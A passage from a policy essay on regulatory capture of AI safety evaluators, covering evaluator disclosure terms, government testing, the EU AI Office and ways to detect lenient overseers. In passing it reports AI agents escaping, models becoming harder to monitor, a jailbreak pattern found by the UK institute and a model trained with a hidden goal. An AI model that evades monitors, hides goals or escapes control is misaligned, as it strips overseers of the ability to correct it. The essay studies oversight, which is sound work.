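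During those weeks, colleagues of some of the same people were investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues were able to open their report with a statement about redactions. The company applied two different rules in the same summer, which suggests that evaluators get whatever terms they can negotiate.

### The November terms

Apollo negotiated better terms for its four months at OpenAI. It plans two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and one covering tests, internal use and whether monitors would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the agreement. The main terms, which thezvi quotes, are these:

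1. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
2. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.
3. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.
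4. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, since employees make mistakes and will speculate more freely if their guesses can't be published as fact. But it gives OpenAI a say over exactly the information that outsiders can't get from documents. It may also expose the source, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard when it asks for a statement. Since Apollo logs its formal conversations and can question only approved staff, OpenAI could often guess who the source was. After the dismissals that autumn, employees have probably considered this risk.

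The right to report a refusal is most useful if refusals are rare. If OpenAI attests to nearly everything Apollo asks about, the one point it won't confirm will stand out. But readers learn very little from a refusal if the company refuses often and cites confidentiality each time. A company with something to hide therefore has a reason to refuse routinely.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this category is very wide. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

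The larger restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. The public will therefore learn nothing from Transluce about the systems customers never see, which inside access was supposed to help with. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings and can press the company to act, but it can't tell outsiders whether Transluce did its job well.

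| Assessment | What the company can keep out | What readers learn about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | That OpenAI had a right to redact, but not what it removed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, and staff accounts that nobody attests to or proves | How removals and refusals limit the conclusions |
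| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI declined |
| METR at Anthropic | Certain kinds of information | That most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing |

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October, would allow redaction only for a few purposes and through a time-limited process. Transluce's announcement mentions no deadline for OpenAI's redaction requests, though OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists disclosure periods among its protocols. A deadline matters because a report published three months late may describe a system nobody uses any more. A second time limit would also be useful, after which the removed passages become public unless the company can show that they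 still need protection.

### What the government testers publish

The US testing centre used to publish some of its assessments. In late 2024 it and the British institute released results from joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

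The explanation could be a shortage of staff, since the centre had lost two directors and other employees. Officials may have decided that the results were national security secrets, or companies may have asked the centre to keep them confidential. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right. Confidentiality can't explain everything, though. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a report on them breaks no promise to a developer.

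When the government says nothing, the public hears about its tests from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described security flaws the centre's testers had found in ChatGPT Agent. A company has good reason to describe a flaw it has fixed, because this makes both the testing and the repair look effective, but much less reason to mention one it hasn't fixed. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is a point in OpenAI's favour, though a company risks fairly little by supporting a tester that doesn't publish its findings.

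The British institute publishes much more. It has reported, for example, that its testers found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. It has also shown that results depend on effort, since giving models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance on its simulated networks by up to 59%. Readers can learn from such reports that a safeguard failed and roughly how hard the testers tried, without learning how to repeat the attack.

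The public doesn't get a list of the tests, because ministers won't say which models the institute is examining. If it tests 30 models and publishes results for ten, outsiders can't tell, without seeing the other 20, whether those ten were the most alarming, the most reassuring or the ones whose developers raised no objection.

### Banks, reactors and auditors

Older inspectorates differ widely in how much they publish. US bank supervision is the most secretive. An examination report belongs to the regulator even when the bank holds a copy, and federal rules prohibit a bank from publishing its own rating. Regulators fear that disclosure would cause runs on badly rated banks and make bankers less open with examiners.

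Confidential supervision can hide a bank's problems from the public. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision. The review showed that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Depositors hadn't known about the findings, and neither had anyone who might have asked the Fed why the problems were piling up. At Goldman Sachs, the public heard examiners arguing over a finding only because Carmen Segarra had secretly recorded them.

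The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, publishes its inspection reports and a colour-coded rating of each finding, so a local newspaper can follow a plant's record from quarter to quarter. The agency withholds details about security. If inspectors find a weakness in a plant's defences against attack, the public learns only that there was a finding and whether it was more than minor.

The NRC also has a procedure for trade secrets, in which a company must mark the passage it wants kept secret and explain under oath what harm publishing it would do. The agency then decides. Even if the passage does contain a trade secret, the agency may weigh the company's interest against the public's right to understand the agency's decision. Unlike the November agreements at OpenAI, this procedure leaves the first judgement to the agency and requires the company to give its reasons under oath.

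The nuclear industry also has a confidential inspection system alongside the public one. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to evaluate plants and keeps its reports confidential to encourage frankness. It shared some reports with the NRC, and a campaign group sued for their release. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had provided voluntarily and wouldn't normally publish. The Supreme Court later interpreted this exemption even more broadly. AI developers give the US testing centre models and documents voluntarily, so a journalist's request for them would probably fail.

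Audit oversight is partly confidential. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects an audit firm, it publishes the faults it found in particular audits, without naming the audited companies. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret for a year, then publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems to the board's satisfaction in that time.

This gives the firm a clear reason to act. Let F be the cost of fixing a problem and D the damage that publication would do. A firm that cares only about money will make the repair when

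F < D

If the board published at once, the firm would already have suffered D and would have less to gain from a repair. But the threat of immediate publication gives a firm more reason to avoid the problem, so the audit rule is better at getting problems fixed than at preventing them.

A year is also long, and in practice the wait can be longer. The board inspected Deloitte in 2007 and issued its report in May 2008, but did not publish the confidential criticisms until October 2011. For AI, the period would have to be weeks. The overseer would also need to judge strictly whether a problem had been fixed, since a captured overseer could keep any criticism secret by declaring the problem fixed.

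### What publication changed

Research in these fields suggests that publication affects inspectors as well as the companies they inspect. A 1989 law required US bank regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders, though not their examination reports. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that regulators afterwards issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly available information. The same law also strengthened regulators' powers during a banking crisis, so publication may not explain all of these changes. Still, they are consistent with some regulators having been slow to act because nobody was watching them.

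Publication can also cost companies business. Albert Nagy's *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014) found that smaller audit firms lost market share after the oversight board released its criticisms of them. The audit rule works only if this loss is large, and here it seems to have been.

In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and below that cutoff. He found that after a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry improved their compliance, and he estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction. Publicity might also work on AI companies, whose employees can easily find other jobs,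 but the effect may be weaker because there are only a handful of frontier developers and all of them already get plenty of publicity.

Publication can also make inspectors more lenient. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined cities that make restaurants display hygiene grades, and found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. An inspector who posts a B in the window has to face the owner's anger, and may decide that the kitchen is clean enough for an A. An embedded evaluator who shares an office with the people she criticises would feel the same pressure.

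Fears about the effects of publication are sometimes exaggerated. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators published stress test results for the 19 largest banks by name. Ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. No run followed, although depositors had reason to stay calm because the Treasury had promised to supply any capital the banks couldn't raise. An AI company that publishes a bad safety result has no such backstop, but it also has no depositors who could start a run.

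None of this research covers AI evaluators, but it makes the companies' position look weaker. The argument for secrecy is strongest in banking, and regulators there have published more over time without the system collapsing.

### Ways to publish part of a secret

Evaluators can tell readers what kind of information they have withheld without revealing it. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed in an online comment what the published version left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He repeated that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. Such a list does a company almost no harm. Readers still have to trust the evaluator, but they know which parts of the argument depend on that trust. Reports would be better still if they marked each gap with the reason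 for the removal and the conclusion that the missing passage supports.

Delayed disclosure suits security flaws, and software companies already practise it. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* asks outside hackers to keep a flaw in its systems confidential until the company authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, it also reports them privately first and usually waits for consent before publishing. But under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to publish without consent in certain circumstances. Embedded evaluators could reasonably ask for the same right over flaws they find at OpenAI, with a fixed date after which they may publish whether or not the company has fixed the flaw.

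Some findings are too dangerous to publish even after a delay. Legislators can read these in private, as congressional committees do with intelligence. The NRC sends Congress a yearly report on security inspections, with the details in a restricted version and a summary for the public. A serious weakness of private briefings is that legislators may not be allowed to get help in judging what they hear. After a secret briefing on a surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't evaluate it because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. The public learned of his letter more than two years later. Legislators who are told in private that a model's monitoring has failed will need an engineer who is also allowed to hear the details.

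Aggregate statistics work well for nuclear plants because there are dozens of them, but five AI developers are too few to stay anonymous. After a report that two of the five had switched off their monitoring, the other three would announce that they had not, and everyone could identify the two. That might be good for the public, but companies would foresee it and resist sharing the data. Statistics about a single company are more promising. An evaluator could publish how many serious incidents she reviewed, how many the company's own monitors had caught and how long repairs took, without describing any incident.

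Evaluators could also keep a public log of the access they asked for and the answers they got. This would have helped outsiders judge the December dispute between Apollo and OpenAI. Each entry could give the date, the type of material, the reason for asking, the answer and the number of days it took. If a request would reveal a secret project, the entry could describe it in general terms. But an evaluator who expects a refusal may not ask, either because it seems pointless or to avoid a quarrel, and the log would then make the access look better than it was.

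### One finding with a trade secret in it

Suppose that an evaluator inside a company discovers four things:

1. The company has a new training method that makes its models reason in fewer written words, so they are much cheaper to run. Rivals would love to know how it works.
2. The method has made the models' reasoning harder to follow.
3. The company's monitors used to catch 80% of the misbehaviour that testers planted. On models trained the new way, they catch 50%.
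4. An engineer says that managers saw these figures a month before they let staff use the first such model internally.

What the public would learn depends on whose rules apply:

| Rules | What the public learns |
|---|---|
| Bank supervision | Nothing, unless the regulator issues a formal order or the company collapses |
| Nuclear power | Everything except how the method works, if the regulator accepts the company's sworn request |
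| Audit oversight | Nothing for a year, then the criticism of the monitoring if the company hasn't fixed it |
| Apollo's terms | That monitoring got worse, but possibly not the figures, and what managers knew only with proof or an attestation |
| Transluce's terms | Nothing while the model remains internal |

Only the workings of the method are clearly a trade secret. The evaluator could publish this: "Because of a change in training, the company's monitors caught 50% of planted misbehaviour, down from 80%. The company asked us to withhold the nature of the change as a trade secret, and we agreed. Our conclusion does not depend on that detail." This would show readers how serious the problem is while giving rivals very little they could use.

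The engineer's account takes more work. Before asking the company, the evaluator should look for a document that shows when managers saw the figures, such as the slides from the meeting. If she finds one, she can publish the date without involving the engineer. If she doesn't, and the company won't attest to the date, Apollo's rule would still let her report that it declined. That report might harm the company more than the truth would, which gives it some reason to answer.

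The company could object that even the published version gives too much away, because a rival that learns of a training change with this side effect may guess that somebody has found a way to shorten models' reasoning and start looking for it. This is a fair argument, but the company should not be the one to judge it. Under Transluce's terms, such a dispute can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, all of whom have a duty to the company or the foundation that controls it. An outside arbiter who had to answer within ten working days would be more convincing. The arbiter could also order a compromise, such as publishing "by more than a quarter" now and the exact figures in six months.

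Ten working days is still long enough for a company to launch the model. The evaluator should therefore be able to publish one sentence immediately, saying that she has found a serious weakness in the monitoring and that she and the company disagree about how much she can reveal.

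## Would legal powers of access or several overseers make capture harder?

Private evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to let them in. A law could take that decision away from the companies, and Europe began to test this approach in August 2026. Governments could also appoint several overseers, so that a company that won over one would still face the others. This idea has a long history in the theory of regulation.

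### What Europe can demand

In the spring of 2026 European officials depended on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI had offered them access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not produced any access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 2 August the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes what it can now do:

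1. Send a company a formal request for documents and explanations, with a deadline.
2. Evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.
3. Require the company to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. Fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation.

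For an evaluation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for source code. Article 92, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mondaq mentions interviews and inspections of premises only for certain AI systems, such as products that a developer builds on its own model. METR's six employees at Anthropic have no legal right to be there, but they probably see more of a developer's daily work than European officials could demand to see.

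Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Many of the questions were about copyright and training data. Developers of the most advanced models also had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release.

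OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions about the summer's incidents, asking how many there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

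Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### What officials still depend on

A legal right of access removes the pressure that the renewal model describes, because a company can't punish a harsh report by refusing the next request. Both companies answered the Commission's questions. But officials still depend on others for information, expertise, legal authority and political backing.

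Even when overseers can legally demand information, the company still writes the answers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, told reporters in November that the AI Office had received incident reports but had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and their supporters point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about things like computing use and test results.

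A large fine deters lying only if regulators might discover the lie. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion hides a failure. The maximum fine is €600 million, but if the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected fine is only €60 million. The developer could easily lose more than that if disclosing the failure delayed a major launch. Doubling the chance of discovery would deter the developer as much as doubling the fine, but regulators would need staff who can read training logs.

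The think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission could hire outside experts to fill the gap, but many of the best qualified work for evaluators that need developers' permission for their other projects. An expert who tests an OpenAI model for the Commission might still hope that OpenAI will invite her back the following year.

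The EU AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover models in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. Until a court settles this, a company can contest questions about its internal systems, and officials who want to avoid a lawsuit may ask for less information.

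Legal powers of access also depend on political backing. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension. An official in Brussels doesn't have to worry about her own access, but her superiors may worry about retaliation from Washington. The European Commission also calls informal compliance dialogues with companies a "first tool of choice", which gives it a respectable reason to delay tougher action.

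The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on the models. These channels could do more than the fines to prevent capture because they give the Office information that the developer hasn't chosen to send.

### Private auditors or the National Security Agency

Congress has to choose between two kinds of compulsory oversight. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, wants the government to do the reviews itself. On 10 November he introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, New York Republican. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* sets out its main terms:

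- Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one after substantial changes, the developer must give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, along with information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment.
- The NSA looks for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
- It has 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30.
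- The developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but it may go ahead if the government misses the deadline.

Gottheimer says that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, supports his view with a comparison of nine auditing regimes, including nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft certification. In industries with severe, uncertain risks and sensitive information, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves.

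They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could do security audits, governance reviews and tests that need only a model's answers. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing in each industry but don't measure how well it works, and they assume that regimes work best when the auditor suits the risk. They rate public bodies as the most independent auditors because the public can scrutinise them, although they call these ratings idealised. The New York Fed was also a public body, yet managers there weakened examiners' findings. The case for public testers is stronger on access and clearances than on resistance to capture.

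Under Gottheimer's bill the NSA wouldn't need a developer's goodwill, but the deadline would give developers a reason to want a slow or understaffed reviewer. If the agency could finish four reviews in 60 days and developers submitted ten models, the other six could go on sale unreviewed. A company could cause such a backlog without influencing any reviewer, by lobbying for a small agency budget or submitting many modified models at once. Without the deadline, however, an agency could block a company it disliked by never finishing its review. A better rule might let the agency extend the review once more if it published its reasons.

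Neither bill is likely to pass before January, so both will probably have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Its Democratic majorities should help Gottheimer, but Trump could veto a bill that made review mandatory. His executive order of 2 June set up only voluntary testing and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

### Giving a third party a seat

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a different remedy in their article *Tripartism* (1991). They argue that regulation works best when a company complies willingly and the regulator forgives honest lapses. This cooperation develops when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, because each can respond next time if the other behaves badly. But repeated dealings also let them trade favours. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion makes this harder, but it also hinders trust.

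Their solution is to empower a public-interest group, such as a trade union in workplace safety. It would get three things:

1. All the information that the regulator has.
2. A seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
3. The same legal standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

A company that had won over the regulator would still have to worry about the group, which could see the evidence and bring a case itself. Suppose hiding a problem is worth 100 to a company and winning over the regulator would cost 50, so the company has a reason to try. If winning over the group would cost another 60, the total of 110 would be more than hiding the problem is worth. But if the group is poor and would settle for 20, the company could win over both for 70.

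Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that a company could capture the group too, so they propose letting other groups compete for its place. A company that captures one group may then soon face another. This competition protects better against favours than against shared beliefs. If the regulator's staff and the group's staff trained in the same laboratories and trust the same researchers, both can adopt the company's outlook without the company having to influence each separately. A group can also be too zealous, and demanding punishment for every lapse would destroy the cooperation that Ayres and Braithwaite want to protect.

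Confidentiality would be a major obstacle in AI, because a group with all of the regulator's information would know a company's trade secrets. Governments could instead clear a few named people from each group, along with an engineer to advise them.

Europe already has some elements of tripartism. The scientific panel can raise an alert that leads to an evaluation, and businesses that build on a model can file complaints. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes civil society and industry, elected a co-chair from each in November. But none of these groups has both the regulator's information and the power to bring a case. Tripartism is still mostly a theory for AI, and nobody has tested whether it would reduce capture there.

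### Several evaluators, or the mildest of several

Governments could also have two or more evaluators answer the same question, which OpenAI's arrangement doesn't do. Leicht argues that it is unreasonable to expect the government to rely on one organisation, or anyone to trust one organisation never to make a mistake. He also thinks there are currently too few capable evaluators.

The value of a second evaluator depends on whether the developer can choose between the two evaluators' reports. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing or excusing a serious problem, independently of the others.

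| Number of evaluators | Problem stays hidden if every report counts | Problem stays hidden if the developer submits the report it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 51% |
| 3 | 3% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

With the same five evaluators, the problem almost always comes out under the first rule and usually stays hidden under the second. Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer might shop around by commissioning several assessments and publishing the most favourable one. To prevent this, a law could require developers to register each assessment before it starts and file the result with the government, even if they cut the assessment short.

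As with inspectors on a team, the figures in the middle column hold only if the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. If two evaluators rely on the same donor, who dislikes criticism of a particular developer, both may excuse the same problem. If this happens 20% of the time, and each evaluator otherwise has a 12.5% chance of missing the problem independently, each still misses it 30% of the time, but both miss it about 21% of the time instead of 9%. Evaluators with different funders, and preferably different professional backgrounds, are therefore more useful than the same number who share them.

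Governments are good candidates for additional overseers because each pays its own testers. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute, which had no legal right to insist on access. If the White House made the same request about Europe, a developer would have to weigh the president's anger against a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. A second overseer adds less protection if the first one's government can shut it out.

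### Objections to building more oversight

Opponents of AI regulation can use the fear of capture to argue for leaving companies alone. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, cites a Cato Institute study that treats audit requirements as a natural place for capture to occur. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the FRONTIER Act, and that Vice President JD Vance is uneasy about frontier companies asking for rules. OpenAI's support deserves suspicion, but it doesn't prove capture, because a company can also want one federal standard instead of fifty state ones.

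Even if some capture is likely, abolishing oversight makes sense only if it is what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, meaning that the public would be better off without the oversight. Competition can hurt a developer whose product disappoints its customers, but it does little to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was attacked as a result of a test it had no part in.

The newsletter's more persuasive objection is that oversight may protect large companies from new rivals, because compliance has fixed costs. A $25 million annual assessment would take 0.5% of revenue from a company with $5 billion in revenue and 25% from one with $100 million. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by requiring licensed verifiers only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. But smaller companies that still count as large developers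 would need annual audits, and they could have to compete with the largest companies for the same few auditors.

Capture could make this worse. Assessors who learned their trade at today's leading developers may treat those companies' methods as the only safe ones and reject a newcomer that uses others. Amuse on X suggests publishing waiting times, giving written reasons for rejections and letting a developer carry its evidence from one assessor to another. The first two seem worthwhile and easy to do. The third would make it easier for a developer to leave an incompetent assessor, but also an honest one, so the first assessor's findings should go with the evidence.

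Closeness can also help oversight, as defenders of resident inspectors argue. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some capture is desirable, when a regulator's leniency benefits both the public and the company. When its powers began, the AI Office had presumably learned much of what it knew from its dialogues with companies, whereas lawyers will probably write the answers to its formal requests.

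Officials who have spent a year in friendly talks with a company may be reluctant to open a case against it. The AI Office could reduce this risk by having one team hold the dialogues and another decide when to evaluate a model or impose a fine.

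## How could outsiders tell that an overseer has been captured?

An official who never opens a case against a company she knows well may be captured, or may have good reason to be patient with it. Outsiders can't tell which from the lack of cases alone, so they need other evidence.

Carpenter and Moss say that anyone alleging capture should show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
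2. That policy moved away from this and towards the industry's interests.
3. That the industry intended the move, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few accusations meet the third condition, because companies rarely leave a record of improper influence, so accusers often offer a motive instead. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the killing. The police should question the son, but the argument isn't enough evidence to convict him.

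Moss and Carpenter consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct US agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, the case closest to full proof of capture. Even there, they think nobody has really proved that the airlines' own actions caused the board's decisions. Other well-known cases look weaker on inspection. For example, scholars have often blamed established broadcasters for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, but Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found no evidence of improper pressure and that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

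The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, calls the definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. Cary Coglianese writes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that people see capture everywhere partly because there are always plenty of policies to disagree with. In an essay republished by ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring an agency against the laws it is supposed to carry out. That could work for the European AI Office, which has a statute to enforce, but private evaluators in the United States have none. The nearest substitute is probably the developer's published safety commitments, but a developer that promised very little could then pass easily.

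This standard suits a public accusation, which can ruin careers. A government doesn't need nearly as much proof to send in a second inspector.

### Two examiners for the same bank

The best evidence on how to detect a lenient overseer comes from American banks that two regulators examine in turn. A bank can choose its regulator by choosing its type of charter, so a simple comparison of regulators can't separate their leniency from differences between the banks that chose them. But under rules that followed a 1994 law, many state-chartered banks in good condition alternate between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule fixed in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

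Both kinds of examiner use the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination alternate between the two.

| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the grade for a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital. Some began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before the federal team arrived. Lending grew at the same rate under both sets of examiners, so the tougher federal ones don't seem to have restricted credit, at least in the short run.

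Leniency was associated with worse results later. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", one rated 4 or 5. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's bailout money. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about calling this cause and effect, because lenient examiners weren't assigned to states at random.

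This looks very like capture, and Agarwal and colleagues (2012) named capture as a partial explanation in the abstract of an early draft. The abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* as published in 2014 reports no support for explanations based on regulators' self-interest. The 2013 version gives the reasons:

- The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher. State examiners apparently worried about what closing a bank would do to local jobs and lending.
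- States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were less lenient. Some of the softness was probably a lack of skill.
- Leniency did not track measures of corruption in state government.
- Where more examiners left for jobs in finance, state ratings were tougher. If banks had been rewarding leniency with jobs, the opposite should have happened.

State examiners were especially lenient with large banks, possibly because these banks pay them higher fees, employ more local people, or are harder to understand.

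The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state regulators' professional body, objected strongly to the early draft. CSBS (2012) argued that state and federal examiners consult each other throughout, that many examinations are joint efforts, and that nobody had shown the harsher rating to be the right one. The objection about joint work is weaker than it looks, because the 2013 results held when the researchers left out the larger banks that both agencies examine together, and consultation should bring examiners' ratings closer together. The objection about harshness is fair, and only the record of later distress partly addresses it.

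Agarwal and colleagues therefore have good evidence for the first two of Carpenter and Moss's conditions, if the public interest means sound banks, but almost none for the third. A state official who is lenient with a bank to save jobs in a recession may be making a mistake, or may be doing what local voters want.

Their method also measures only how lenient one overseer is compared with another. If federal and state examiners had absorbed the banks' outlook equally, their ratings would have matched.

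### What ten clean reports can show

Outsiders often have only one overseer's published record and nothing to compare it to. Suppose an honest overseer would find and report a serious fault in 30% of assessments and a captured one in only 10%. If someone who starts with a 10% suspicion of capture reads ten reports in a row with no serious fault, their suspicion should rise to about 58%, assuming the assessments are independent.

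An honest overseer would produce such a run with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and a captured one with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The suspicion should therefore rise to

(0.1 × 0.35) / (0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.028) ≈ 58%

That calculation assumes there were faults to find. If there is instead an even chance that the companies are safe, the same record raises the probability of capture only from 10% to about 13%, because any overseer would give safe companies ten clean reports.

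| Serious faults reported in ten assessments | Suspicion if the companies certainly have faults | Suspicion if there is an even chance they have none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 13% |
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 2% | 2% |

In the last column, an overseer who reports one serious fault looks more suspicious than one who reports none, because the single fault proves that the companies aren't perfectly safe and makes the nine clean reports harder to explain. A captured overseer who understood this would do better to report no faults.

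These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of serious faults at AI companies. But the example shows that outsiders can't tell from an overseer's silence whether the overseer has been captured unless they know how many faults there were to find.

### Planting a fault

The most direct test is to plant faults and see whether the overseer reports them. Airport security agencies do this when they send undercover staff through checkpoints with dummy weapons. In AI, a tester could add doctored transcripts to the records an evaluator reads, or give her a copy of a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

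In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. The exercise tested the teams' skill and methods, but the same design could test whether an overseer is willing to report what it finds.

Outsiders can plant faults and see whether the overseer reports them. Because the testers know which faults they planted, the test works whether or not the company is safe. Suppose an honest overseer reports 80% of planted faults and a captured one reports 40%. If an overseer reports only four out of ten, a 10% probability that she has been captured rises to more than 80%.

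An evaluator who misses a fault could be incompetent rather than captured. Her working notes would help show whether she never saw the fault or noticed it and left it out of her report. Testers could also plant similar faults at several companies. An unskilled evaluator should miss them at about the same rate everywhere, while a captured one should miss more at the company that captured her. This test would not detect an evaluator who was lenient toward the whole industry.

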